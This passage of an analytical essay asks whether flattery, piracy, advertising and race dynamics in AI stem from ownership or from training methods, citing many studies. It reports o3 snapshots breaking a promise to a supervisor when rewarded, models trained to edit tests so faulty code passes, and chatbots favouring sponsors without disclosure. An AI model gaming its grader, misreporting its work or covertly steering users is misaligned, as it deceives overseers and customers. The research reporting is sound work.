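They applied this to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken during a long run of reinforcement learning that targeted ability and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training continued. Their choices changed little in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so they had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

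In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task. This time the documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. An early snapshot broke its promise in 40 percent of runs when the grader rewarded finishing and in 24 percent when the grader rewarded honesty. The gap was wider for a late snapshot, at 87 and 9 percent, so its apparent honesty depended heavily on whether honesty seemed to earn the reward.

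Højmark and colleagues think reinforcement learning is the main cause, since following the grader earns a high score on almost any task. Their explanation doesn't involve profit, and one case suggests that a profit motive isn't needed. Redwood Research, a non-profit, trained two existing models on coding tasks with rewards only for passing automatic tests, and both models learned to edit the tests. This training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Redwood made these models to study cheating, so the results don't show how often a careful non-profit would produce the fault by accident.

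The evidence that reward-seeking rises during ordinary training comes from one run of one company's model, on mostly short programming tasks. Other companies' models show related signs. For example, the output of early snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 included speculation about what a grader would check and answers tailored to it. A public laboratory might see less of this because it could afford less reinforcement learning, but that difference would disappear if a government funded the laboratory properly.

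### Who decides what to fix

A supporter of the ownership argument can accept all of this and reply that companies still decide which faults to fix and when a model is ready. Schneier makes this criticism about both flattery and unfounded confidence. OpenAI's account of its release process in 2025 gives some support, since tests for harm by malicious users could block a release, while tests for hallucination and deception were mostly used to track progress. After the GPT-4o episode, the company promised to treat such faults as reasons to delay a release.

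At least one partial fix was easy to apply and had been public for 18 months before the GPT-4o update. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues placed a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers before each conversation, then had the preference model score it. Using those scores to choose among answers produced less sycophancy than using the ordinary scores. But even when the researchers used an ideal scorer that always preferred the truth to pick from 4,096 answers by a model told to flatter, about a quarter of the chosen answers were still sycophantic on the hardest misconceptions.

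The reply is strongest for sycophancy, which users reward, and weakest for reward-seeking, which has little commercial benefit. A programming assistant that edits the tests so that its faulty code passes will annoy the people paying for it. If developers decide what to fix based on profit, flattery should last longer than equally hard-to-fix faults that drive customers away. If the training method is the main obstacle, the hardest faults to fix should last longest, whether or not customers like them.

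Companies' internal records would be more direct evidence. If they showed that a company tested a less flattering model, saw people use it less and kept the old one for that reason, that would support the ownership argument far better than another measurement of how much chatbots flatter. If they showed instead that fixes kept failing, or made answers worse in other ways, the training method would be more to blame.

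Researchers could run some experiments without a company's permission. They could train two copies of the same base model, one with users' thumbs-up data and one without, to measure how much that data adds. The Allen Institute publishes snapshots of its models from different stages of training, including reinforcement learning, so researchers could also repeat the promise-breaking test on a model that was not developed for profit.

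## Data, energy, advertising and jobs: what a different owner would change

Flattery and false answers come largely from how developers train models. Other complaints are about where developers get data and electricity, how they make money, and how employers use the models. People make these choices deliberately, so the owner's motives could matter more here.

### Pirated books

In early 2021 Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million more copies from LibGen, a pirate library. The judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, a lawsuit by authors, wrote that the company could have bought books but preferred to steal them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog".

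A judge ruled in 2025 that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, which needs no permission from authors, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,127 for each of the 440,490 claimed books, after fees and costs. Publishers that still hold the rights get half by default, which could bring Bloomsbury about $21 million. Appeals may delay the payments.

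At $20 a copy, five million books would have cost $100 million, a fifteenth of the $1.5 billion settlement. But Anthropic was a new company in 2021 and could hardly have spent that much on books. By the third quarter of 2026, it was taking in $1.5 billion about every eight days. Piracy may well have paid off commercially, as one would expect from the ownership argument.

But Books3 wasn't created for profit. Shawn Presser, an independent programmer, assembled it in 2020 from a pirate site so that people outside the big companies could also train models on books. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that later became a non-profit, included it in the Pile, a free dataset released weeks before Mann's download. The volunteers didn't have the $3.9 million those books would have cost at $20 a copy. Anthropic, which was in a hurry, used the same stolen books.

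Both wanted books because language models need enormous amounts of text. DeepMind researchers published a rule of thumb in 2022 that a model needs 20 tokens for each of its parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1.4 trillion tokens, or nearly 11 million books of 130,000 tokens each, which is too many for any developer to negotiate with each author individually.

The text doesn't have to be stolen, however. In 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. The small models they trained on it performed about as well as Meta's 2023 Llama 2 model of the same size. But Meta trained the next generation of Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, far more than the licensed collection contains. Schneier describes the data behind the Swiss model Apertus as "validated to be licensed for use with AI". That seems too generous. Apertus's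 developers left out websites that had opted out, but a publisher who never opted out has not granted a licence.

A public laboratory can probably accept a weaker model more easily than a company whose customers might leave, so a different owner could reduce piracy. Changing the owner would do less for writers who object to AI learning from their work at all. *Anthropic Wins on Fair Use for Training its LLMs* (Authors Alliance, 2025) recounts that Anthropic also bought printed books, tore off the bindings and scanned the pages. Any developer that did this would owe the author at most the royalty on one sale.

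### Images that nobody checked

In 2022 the German non-profit LAION published a dataset of links to 5.85 billion captioned images. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in December 2023 that 3,226 entries were suspected child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. Stability AI and other companies had already used the dataset, and Stability AI had trained its image generator Stable Diffusion on part of it. LAION withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 released a version with 2,236 links removed.

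Looking at every image for one second would take a person 185 years without sleep. The technique needed too much data for people to check, but the failure was avoidable. Child-protection organisations keep digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and LAION, which had no shareholders demanding an early release, could have worked with them before publishing instead of afterwards.

Thiel could examine the dataset only because LAION had published it. Most companies keep their training data secret, so nobody outside knows how many have made the same mistake. The known cases probably make non-profits look worse, compared with companies, than they are.

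### Who pays data workers, and how much

Developers also need people to label data. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had hired the firm Sama, whose Kenyan workers read descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that a filter could learn to recognise them. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for their work. Sama disputed the pay figures and said workers could earn up to $3.74 after tax.

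A non-profit board controlled OpenAI at the time, and Sama had begun as a non-profit that aimed to reduce poverty through digital work. Universities also regularly hire workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, where Kotaro Hara and colleagues (2018) found median earnings of about $2 an hour. LAION paid nothing to the more than 13,500 volunteers who wrote and rated conversations for its Open Assistant project.

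The technique didn't require such low pay. Time reported that OpenAI's contracts with Sama were worth about $200,000 in total, so doubling the workers' wages would have cost very little. Either a public developer or a company could write a minimum wage into its contracts. Workers' pay also depends on how easily a developer could replace them. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to train models, said in 2025 that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average.

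### Electricity and the choice of grid

The emissions from training a model roughly equal the electricity used multiplied by the carbon the local grid emits per unit of electricity. Alexandra Sasha Luccioni, Sylvain Viguier and Anne-Laure Ligozat (2022) published a detailed account of these emissions for BLOOM, a model that researchers trained on a publicly funded French supercomputer. They compared BLOOM with company models of almost exactly the same size.

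| Model | Developer | Electricity | Grid emissions per kWh | Training emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 1,287 MWh | 429 g | 552 tonnes |
| OPT | Meta | 324 MWh | 231 g | 75 tonnes |
| BLOOM | BigScience (publicly funded) | 433 MWh | 57 g | 25 tonnes |

Meta used a quarter less electricity to train its model than BLOOM's developers did, but emitted three times as much carbon, because BLOOM was trained in France, which gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. Training BLOOM on Meta's grid would have emitted 100 tonnes of carbon instead of about 25. GPT-3 needed much more electricity than either model, partly because OpenAI used older chips. Counting idle equipment and the manufacture of the computers doubles BLOOM's total to about 50 tonnes.

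BLOOM used much more energy per request than companies have reported for their commercial assistants. When Luccioni and colleagues ran it as an online service for 18 days, it received 230,768 requests and used 914 kWh, or about 4 watt-hours per request. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. In June 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, but he didn't explain how the company had measured it.

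Much of the difference comes from newer hardware and from how heavily the machines were used. BLOOM's 16 chips drew power all day but handled only a few hundred requests an hour. A public service with few users would have the same problem. Google also said it had cut the energy per typical prompt by a factor of 33 in a year, and a company that pays for its electricity has a strong incentive to do that. Even so, Google's data centres used more than twice as much electricity in 2024 as in 2020.

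Ordinary chats seem to account for little of OpenAI's power use. ChatGPT's users sent about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. At 0.34 watt-hours each, those prompts would draw an average of about 35 megawatts. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts of computing power that year, more than 50 times as much. Some of the difference is spare capacity, and long reasoning tasks may use far more than the average. But much of the rest must go to training, research and business customers.

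This supports Schneier's point that the technology does not require companies to retrain constantly at the largest scale or run a model on every web search. Owners make those decisions, and commercial competition pushes them to do more of both. His other example, China's smaller and cheaper models, is less convincing. Commercial companies such as Alibaba make many of them, and American limits on chip exports gave those companies a strong reason to use less computing power, regardless of any profit motive.

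*Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI*, by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, praises Apertus for its hydropower and its small training budget. A public laboratory in Canada, which has plenty of hydropower, could copy both, but one in Poland would rely heavily on coal power. A government trying to match the leading American models would also need training runs of a similar size, and public ownership wouldn't make the chips more efficient.

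### From unpaid users to advertisements

The argument that ownership matters is strongest for advertising, because a chatbot has no technical reason to favour one airline over another. However, someone has to pay for a chatbot that doesn't favour advertisers.

More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, most of them without paying, and every answer costs OpenAI money. The company took in $20 billion in 2025 and spent an estimated $9 billion or more on computing. Altman once called combining advertising with AI "unsettling". In December 2025 OpenAI postponed its advertising plans in a "code red" so that staff could focus on improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. It announced the advertisements six weeks later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) linked the decision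 to a possible stock-market listing.

The need for revenue then affected the product's design. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the free plan and the cheapest paid plan show ads, but the more expensive plans don't. Free users can opt out of ads if they accept fewer messages a day. The company matches ads to the conversation and, depending on settings, to past chats. At launch, it kept ads away from the topics of health and politics and did not show them to anyone it believed to be under 18. It says the ads are labelled, appear separately from the answers and never influence them.

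ChatGPT's advertising programme had reached 89 countries by October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). A language model reads the conversation and selects candidate advertisements, separately from the system that writes the reply. This separation is a real safeguard, but OpenAI can change it at any time.

There will be pressure to do so. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year in late August, or about $1 per weekly user. *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026) reports that the price of a thousand views had fallen from $60 to $25 within weeks, and asks whether the business could reach $100 billion by 2030. That would take about $100 per user at today's numbers. Most campaigns already pay for clicks or tailor their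 bids to results such as sales, and OpenAI plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to reach users. Each of these steps gives OpenAI more to gain from influencing what people do.

### What a paid recommendation can do

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how strong that influence could be. They asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a large catalogue and secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent of people chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2 percent did. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning lowered that to 55.5 percent, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7 percent still chose a sponsored book, and hardly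 anyone could identify which books it had promoted.

OpenAI says it does not sell this kind of persuasion. A chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally did little better than the search engine, at 26.8 percent, and ChatGPT's advertisements are even more separate from its answers. The experiment therefore shows a risk in what OpenAI could sell, but it isn't evidence that what OpenAI sells now causes harm. The experiment also tested the choice of a free book, which matters less than the choice of a loan.

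Hidden persuasion may work less well on firm beliefs than on choices such as which of two similar books to buy, where people have no firm belief to defend. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment on universal basic income, covert arguments from an assistant barely changed people's opinions. Disclosure may also work better when beliefs are firm. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, telling participants that a chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive.

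A suggestion is enough to make many existing models favour a sponsor over the customer. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as travel assistants and suggested that they favour certain airlines. Eighteen recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much. The rate was 83 percent for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and 28 percent for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. The models made no false statements about the flights, but when they mentioned a sponsored flight the customer hadn't asked for, they didn't disclose that it was sponsored about two thirds of the time.

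In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on ten open-weight models and found an average rate of 47 percent. The rate fell to 1 percent if the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, which is an easy defence for anyone who knows about it. It might not protect people in financial distress. When told to promote sponsors, the models promoted payday lenders to them in 96 percent of trials.

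Companies built all of these models, but a travel website could download Apertus and give it the same instruction. A model that follows instructions would probably follow this one too. A public developer can keep advertisements out of its own chatbot, but not out of everything that businesses build with its model.

### Whether users would be better off without advertisements

Defenders of advertising say that it pays for people who can't or won't subscribe. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, work this out for a single company that cannot see how much each user values quality. They rank users by a valuation θ between 0 and 1. What the company gains by improving service for a user depends on

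v(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ),

where F(θ) is the share of users with a lower valuation and f(θ) is how densely users cluster at θ. The subtracted term is the cost of tempting better-paying customers to switch to the cheaper plan. If valuations are spread evenly, v(θ) = 2θ − 1, which is negative for the lower half of users. A company that lived on subscriptions alone would offer that half nothing useful. Advertising revenue can make serving some of them worthwhile.

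Advertisements also let the company charge subscribers to the ad-free plan more for the same service, because they make the middle plans a less useful alternative. Ji and colleagues find that in some cases a moderate limit on advertising leaves users better off than either a ban or no limit.

Their result assumes a monopoly, and competitors would limit how much the company could raise prices. ChatGPT's free plan also had no advertisements for three years because investors covered the losses. A government could cover such losses indefinitely if voters agreed. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) proposes publicly funded models for this reason. It also proposes requiring disclosure of paid endorsements and banning advertisements for dangerous products.

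Whether a service carries advertising seems to depend more on how it is funded than on who owns it. Canada's public broadcaster carries television commercials, while the BBC, which is funded mainly by a licence fee, shows none in Britain. Anthropic, a for-profit company, said in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of advertisements. It can do without advertising revenue because most of its income comes from businesses and subscribers.

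### The doctor's assistant

Schneier's example of a doctor's AI assistant is about an employer's decision. Suppose five doctors each see 20 patients a day, and the assistant does enough of the work that one doctor could see all 100. The practice could dismiss four doctors, or keep all five and give each patient five times as long. If enough people were waiting, the five doctors could instead treat 500 patients a day.

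Schneier says market incentives decide the outcome, but the pursuit of profit can lead to different results. A private practice that earns a fee per visit and has a long waiting list makes the most money by keeping its doctors and treating more patients, without giving each one more time. If the practice instead receives a fixed sum for each registered patient, and no new patients want to join, dismissing four doctors on $200,000 each saves $800,000 a year. In both cases, longer appointments increase profit only if patients would otherwise leave.

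The developer's ownership affects jobs mainly through the assistant's price. If the practice has $100,000 a year to spare and the assistant costs $300,000, it must see more patients or dismiss a doctor to pay for it. A free assistant from a public laboratory would remove that pressure. But, as with the school tutors, a cheaper product would also make it easier to dismiss staff, so the overall effect could be to protect jobs or to reduce them.

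A public health service has no shareholders to collect the $800,000, but under a fixed budget its managers still have to decide how to use it. They could shorten the waiting list or lengthen appointments. They could also spend four doctors' salaries on nurses or cancer drugs, which might be better for patients but would put those doctors out of work. And if the finance ministry expects savings from AI and cuts the budget by $400,000, two of the five doctors will probably lose their jobs.

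So far, health services have mostly used AI to do more with the staff they have. In a trial that Great Ormond Street Hospital led in London's public health service, a private company's AI assistant wrote doctors' notes. Doctors spent about 24 percent more of their time directly with patients, appointments became about 8 percent shorter, and emergency doctors saw about 13 percent more patients per shift. The AI in the Swedish breast-screening trial also saved radiologists' time, which a service with too few radiologists can use to clear other work.

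Public employers may have less reason to cut jobs in medicine than in other fields, because there are nearly always more patients waiting. In translation, the European Commission is a public body that both develops its own machine translation system and employs its own translators. Politico reported in 2023 that the Commission's translation staff had shrunk by about 17 percent in a decade. General staff cuts explain part of the decline, but the software made it easier to manage without the people who left.

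## What non-profit and public owners do differently, and what competition forces on them

A chatbot's owner decides whether it carries advertisements and when to release a new version. Long before chatbots existed, economists and lawyers were asking whether non-profits and governments make such decisions better than companies do. Much of their evidence comes from hospitals and nursing homes, because companies, non-profits and governments all run them.

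### When buyers cannot judge what they get

In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that buyers have reason to trust a non-profit more than a company when they can't tell what they are getting, a problem he called contract failure. For example, someone who pays an organisation to feed a stranger abroad can't see whether the food arrived. A company could deliver less than it promised and pay the difference to its shareholders. A non-profit's managers could also deliver less, but they have less to gain because the law bars them from distributing the surplus.

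Chatbots seem to fit his description. People who ask a medical question usually can't judge the answer. But the law only stops managers from distributing profit. They can still want higher salaries, a bigger organisation or a better place in the rankings, and a flattering model that attracts more users might help with all of these.

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the American Business Law Journal, concludes that non-profits are not generally more trustworthy than companies. It argues that comparing what their managers would gain from cheating is not enough, because a manager's decision also depends on the risks. Suppose a company's manager could gain $100,000 by skipping safety checks but faces an expected loss of $150,000 from customers finding out. A non-profit's manager could gain only $20,000 but has no demanding customers and expects to lose nothing, so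 only the non-profit's manager has a financial reason to cheat.

### Cutting costs or improving the service

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a contractor. If a contract could cover everything, the choice wouldn't matter, because the government could demand the same service from its own employees or a contractor. Real contracts can't, so the owner of the facility, such as a prison or hospital, decides anything the contract leaves out.

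In their model, a manager can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality:

value to the public = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

cost of the service = C₀ − c(e)

Here c(e) is the money saved, b(e) is the damage that the saving does to quality, and β(i) is the value of improvements after paying for them. Effort also has a cost, measured in dollars. The best result for society comes when the last dollar of each kind of effort brings exactly one dollar of benefit:

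c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1,

where the prime marks the effect of one more dollar of effort.

A private contractor keeps all the savings and needs nobody's permission to make them. To be paid for an improvement, though, the contractor has to negotiate with the government, and Hart and his co-authors assume that the two sides split the gain equally. The contractor therefore chooses

c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1.

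The first condition no longer includes the damage b, so the contractor cuts costs too much. Because of the ½ in the second, the contractor also does too little to improve quality.

A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change, so the damage counts again. But the government can replace the manager and keep using some of the manager's ideas. If λ is the share of an idea's value that depends on keeping the person who had it, the public manager chooses

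(λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1.

This manager does too little of both. Unless λ is 1, the public manager also improves quality less than a contractor would.

Costs are therefore always lower under private ownership, while quality can be higher or lower. A contractor does better when cutting costs hardly harms the service, as with rubbish collection, or when there is little to cut and public employees have weak incentives. Public ownership does better when the damage from cutting costs nearly cancels the savings, and either improvements matter little or public managers have almost as much reason as contractors to make them. Hart and colleagues think prisons come close to this case, because a company can save money by hiring untrained guards without breaking its contract.

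### A city buys a chatbot tutor

Suppose a city wants a tutoring chatbot for its schools. The contract fixes the hours of service and the number of pupils, but nobody has found a way to write "does not praise wrong answers" into it. The manager can save money by switching to a cheaper model that makes more mistakes, and can also improve the tutor, for example by teaching it to find the step a pupil misunderstood.

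In this example, e thousand dollars of effort saves 20√e thousand dollars, i thousand dollars of effort produces improvements worth 20√i thousand dollars, and λ is one half. The table shows the results in thousands of dollars a year.

| Damage per dollar saved | Owner | Costs saved | Change in quality | Net gain after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | Private | 200 | +80 | 155 |
| 10 cents | Public | 45 | +46 | 79 |
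| 80 cents | Private | 200 | −60 | 15 |
| 80 cents | Public | 10 | +42 | 46 |

If each dollar saved does 10 cents of damage, the company's tutor is cheaper and better. If it does 80 cents of damage, the company still saves just as much, because the pupils bear the damage. The pupils then end up with a worse tutor than they started with. The two owners do equally well when the damage is about 63 cents.

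Competition can change this result. If customers can judge quality and switch between rival suppliers, a company loses money whenever cutting costs makes its product worse, and private ownership works best. Hart and his co-authors thought this made a strong case for letting parents choose private schools at public expense. They thought the case was weaker for hospitals, because patients often can't tell when a hospital has skimped on their care.

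Programmers can often run a chatbot's code and see within minutes whether it works. A pupil who is praised for a wrong answer, like a hospital patient, can't easily judge the quality of the help. The case for private ownership is therefore stronger for programming assistants than for tutors or medical advisers, even if they all use the same model.

The city could also test the tutor before paying. Hart and his co-authors favour private weapons makers partly because armies can write performance tests into the contract. But most popular AI benchmarks reward guessing, so a city that based payment on benchmark scores might buy a tutor that answers every question, even when the answer is a guess.

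### Deaths in nursing homes

Private equity firms buy businesses, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) compares 1,674 American nursing homes that such firms bought in 128 deals between 2000 and 2017 with other for-profit homes. It uses records of 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans.

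A simple before-and-after comparison showed deaths rising by only 0.3 percentage points, but the homes had also begun to admit healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm. The researchers therefore compared patients by how close they lived to a home owned by private equity. Living closer makes a patient more likely to go there but should not otherwise affect survival. By this estimate, going to such a home raised the chance of dying during the stay or the next 90 days by about 2 percentage points, a relative increase of 11 percent, which implies about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years.

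The new owners cut hours per patient by 3 percent for nursing assistants, who help patients move around and keep them clean. The homes also hired more registered nurses, which may have protected the sickest patients. Deaths rose by about 14 percent among lower-risk patients and 8 percent among higher-risk ones. The homes' official quality ratings also fell, but earlier research had found that families hardly respond to those ratings, so publishing them did little to penalize the owners for cutting quality.

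Every home in the comparison was run for profit, so the study measures what happens when owners pursue profit harder and provides little evidence about how a charity would have done. For AI, the study is better evidence about investors who want their money back quickly than about companies in general.

Other studies of nursing homes have mixed results. *Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes* (Braun, Jung and colleagues, 2021) compared long-stay residents of 302 homes that private equity had bought with residents of other for-profit homes. Those in the private equity homes had more emergency visits and more hospital stays for conditions that good routine care can often control. But *Comparative Performance of Private Equity–Owned US Nursing Homes During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Braun, Yun and colleagues, 2020) found no significant difference in COVID-19 cases or deaths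 across 11,470 homes with different owners, although private equity homes were less likely to have a week's supply of masks and gowns.

Competition may explain some of the variation. Gupta and colleagues cite a study by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, which found that private equity increased the availability of nurses where nursing homes had many competitors and reduced it where they had few. This is roughly what Hart and colleagues would expect.

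According to *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*, nursing homes that switched from non-profit to for-profit status declined afterward on some measures of quality. Those that switched the other way generally improved, but they had begun to improve before the switch, so the new status can't explain all of the improvement.

### Hospitals that changed status

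Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, followed 133 American hospitals that changed from public or non-profit to for-profit between 1984 and 1995, and 81 that made the opposite change. They compared each hospital with its own earlier record and adjusted for differences in patients' health.

One to two years after a hospital became for-profit, its patients were 9 percentage points more likely to die within a year of admission than patients had been five or more years before the change. Staffing had also fallen, and profit margins later rose. Deaths did not rise in this way at hospitals that gave up for-profit status, which suggests that the disruption of changing owners did not cause the increase.

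Three or more years after the change, the increase had disappeared in the main analysis, though a second analysis still found an increase of about 5 points. Picone and colleagues suggest that the new managers cut too deeply, saw the results and partly reversed the cuts. The 9-point figure is imprecise because only about 200 of the 73,503 admissions in the study fell in those first two years. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 17 points.

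A much larger study by Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha found no harm when hospitals became for-profit. It compared 237 hospitals that converted in the 2000s with 631 others, covering 6.7 million patients in all. Healthcare Dive reports that profit margins improved by 2.2 percent at the converting hospitals and 0.4 percent at the others, while death rates and the share of poor patients did not change. Jha called the focus on profit status "a distraction" in the Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014).

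Private equity purchases have even coincided with better results at some hospitals. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions*, which covers more than 21 million patients, found that the 30-day death rate for heart attack patients fell by 1.4 percentage points after a purchase, relative to other hospitals, with no significant differences in death rates for the other four conditions. However, *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* found that 71 percent of nurses at for-profit hospitals called their staffing levels unsafe, compared with 54 percent at non-profits.

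The hospital results may have improved because poor care became harder to hide. Medicare began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart attacks in 2007, and referring doctors can judge a hospital better than a frail patient can judge a nursing home. If so, the profit motive does the most damage where customers can neither judge the service nor easily leave. Chatbot users can leave easily, but they often can't judge well whether an answer is true.

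### A race that careful teams lose

Competition may prevent an owner from being as careful as it wants to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this could happen with a model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and m, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is

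score = skill − safety,

and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − h, where h is the enmity between teams. At h = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at h = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

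Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team lowers its safety s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by m. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × h. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n if there are n teams, and in that case it has added to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

s × h / m = 1/n, so s = m / (h × n),

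up to the maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity means less safety. When skill matters more, teams are safer, because skimping on precautions gains them less.

Disaster becomes more likely when every team knows every other team's skill. The most skilled team wins, but the second-best could overtake it by being less safe. If the leader has safety s and a skill advantage of d, the second team has to drop its own safety to just below s − d to overtake it, and that is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − h) × s, where h is the enmity between the teams. These are equal when s = d/h, so that is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. With a skill gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's AI has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster.

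The table applies the formulas to a race where m is 2, so skill can add up to twice as much to a team's score as abandoning all precautions would.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know no one's skill | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

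Adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own skill. In that case, only unskilled teams take risks, and an unskilled team is less likely to win against many rivals. With m at 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from about 2 percent with two teams to about 0.5 percent with five.

These percentages illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down and that the race has one winner. Neither assumption holds for today's chatbots, because business customers pay for reliability and developers lose their lead within months. The model fits better if the first team to reach some level of ability could prevent the others from catching up.

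These equations don't include profit. Enmity between teams could come from commercial rivalry, ideology or fear, and the teams could be states. Armstrong and colleagues mention building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects as ways to reduce enmity. States have risked safety for speed before. In October 1957, one of Britain's state-owned Windscale reactors caught fire after the government had pressed the staff to produce material for a hydrogen bomb quickly.

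Public ownership could therefore help or hurt. Suppose five companies with an enmity of 0.5 are replaced by two national projects, each of which would regard the other's success as a catastrophe. If all the teams know one another's skill, the risk falls only from 45 to 42 percent, because the extra enmity almost cancels the benefit of having fewer teams. If the enmity between the two projects were also 0.5, the risk would fall to 23 percent.

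### Is competition just another name for capitalism?

A supporter of the ownership argument can reply that blaming competition concedes the point, because competition for profit is a central part of capitalism. Companies race because investors will take their money elsewhere if a rival gets ahead. Even OpenAI, which started as a non-profit, soon needed investors' money to keep up.

Marx thought the same about factories, writing that free competition imposes the laws of capitalist production on each capitalist from outside, whether or not that person means well. He cited 26 pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood's, that petitioned in 1863 for a law to limit children's working hours because none of them felt able to shorten the hours alone.

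This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks kinder owners would be enough. It also explains how a non-profit can behave like its competitors without anyone in charge becoming greedy. But the potters asked for a law that would bind every firm, which would leave the firms in private hands. A safety rule for all AI developers could work the same way and might be much easier to introduce than public ownership.

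The reply is weaker when states compete. The Soviet Union had no shareholders and still raced to build nuclear weapons. Military rivalry also arises without a capitalist state involved, as when the Soviet Union and China, both communist, fought on their border in 1969. Ending competition for profit would remove one reason to race but leave military rivalry in place.

### The risks of a public owner

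Hart and his co-authors first assume a government that wants what is best for the public, then consider two kinds of politician who don't. A corrupt politician sells a public service too cheaply to a company for a bribe, so corruption leads to too much privatisation. A politician who needs the votes of public employees keeps too many services in-house and overstaffs them. So whether to fear public AI more than private contracts depends partly on which of these problems a country has.

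Public managers' weak incentives may matter less in research. Scientists who publish under their own names keep their reputations when they change jobs, so they have a reason to look for improvements even when an employer could replace them. Governments can also make public laboratories compete. The United States set up a second nuclear weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952, partly to put pressure on the first, Los Alamos. But such competition could bring back some of the haste that public ownership was supposed to remove.

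Surveillance is a harder problem. In an essay on Canada published on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Sanders describe how OpenAI had flagged conversations about gun violence between ChatGPT and the person responsible for a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Employees wanted to tell the police, but the company refused. They argue that a public developer's rules for such cases would be open to democratic debate, while companies decide theirs in secret. But if a government agency ran the chatbot, the state would hold everyone's conversations from the start, including those of journalists and political opponents.

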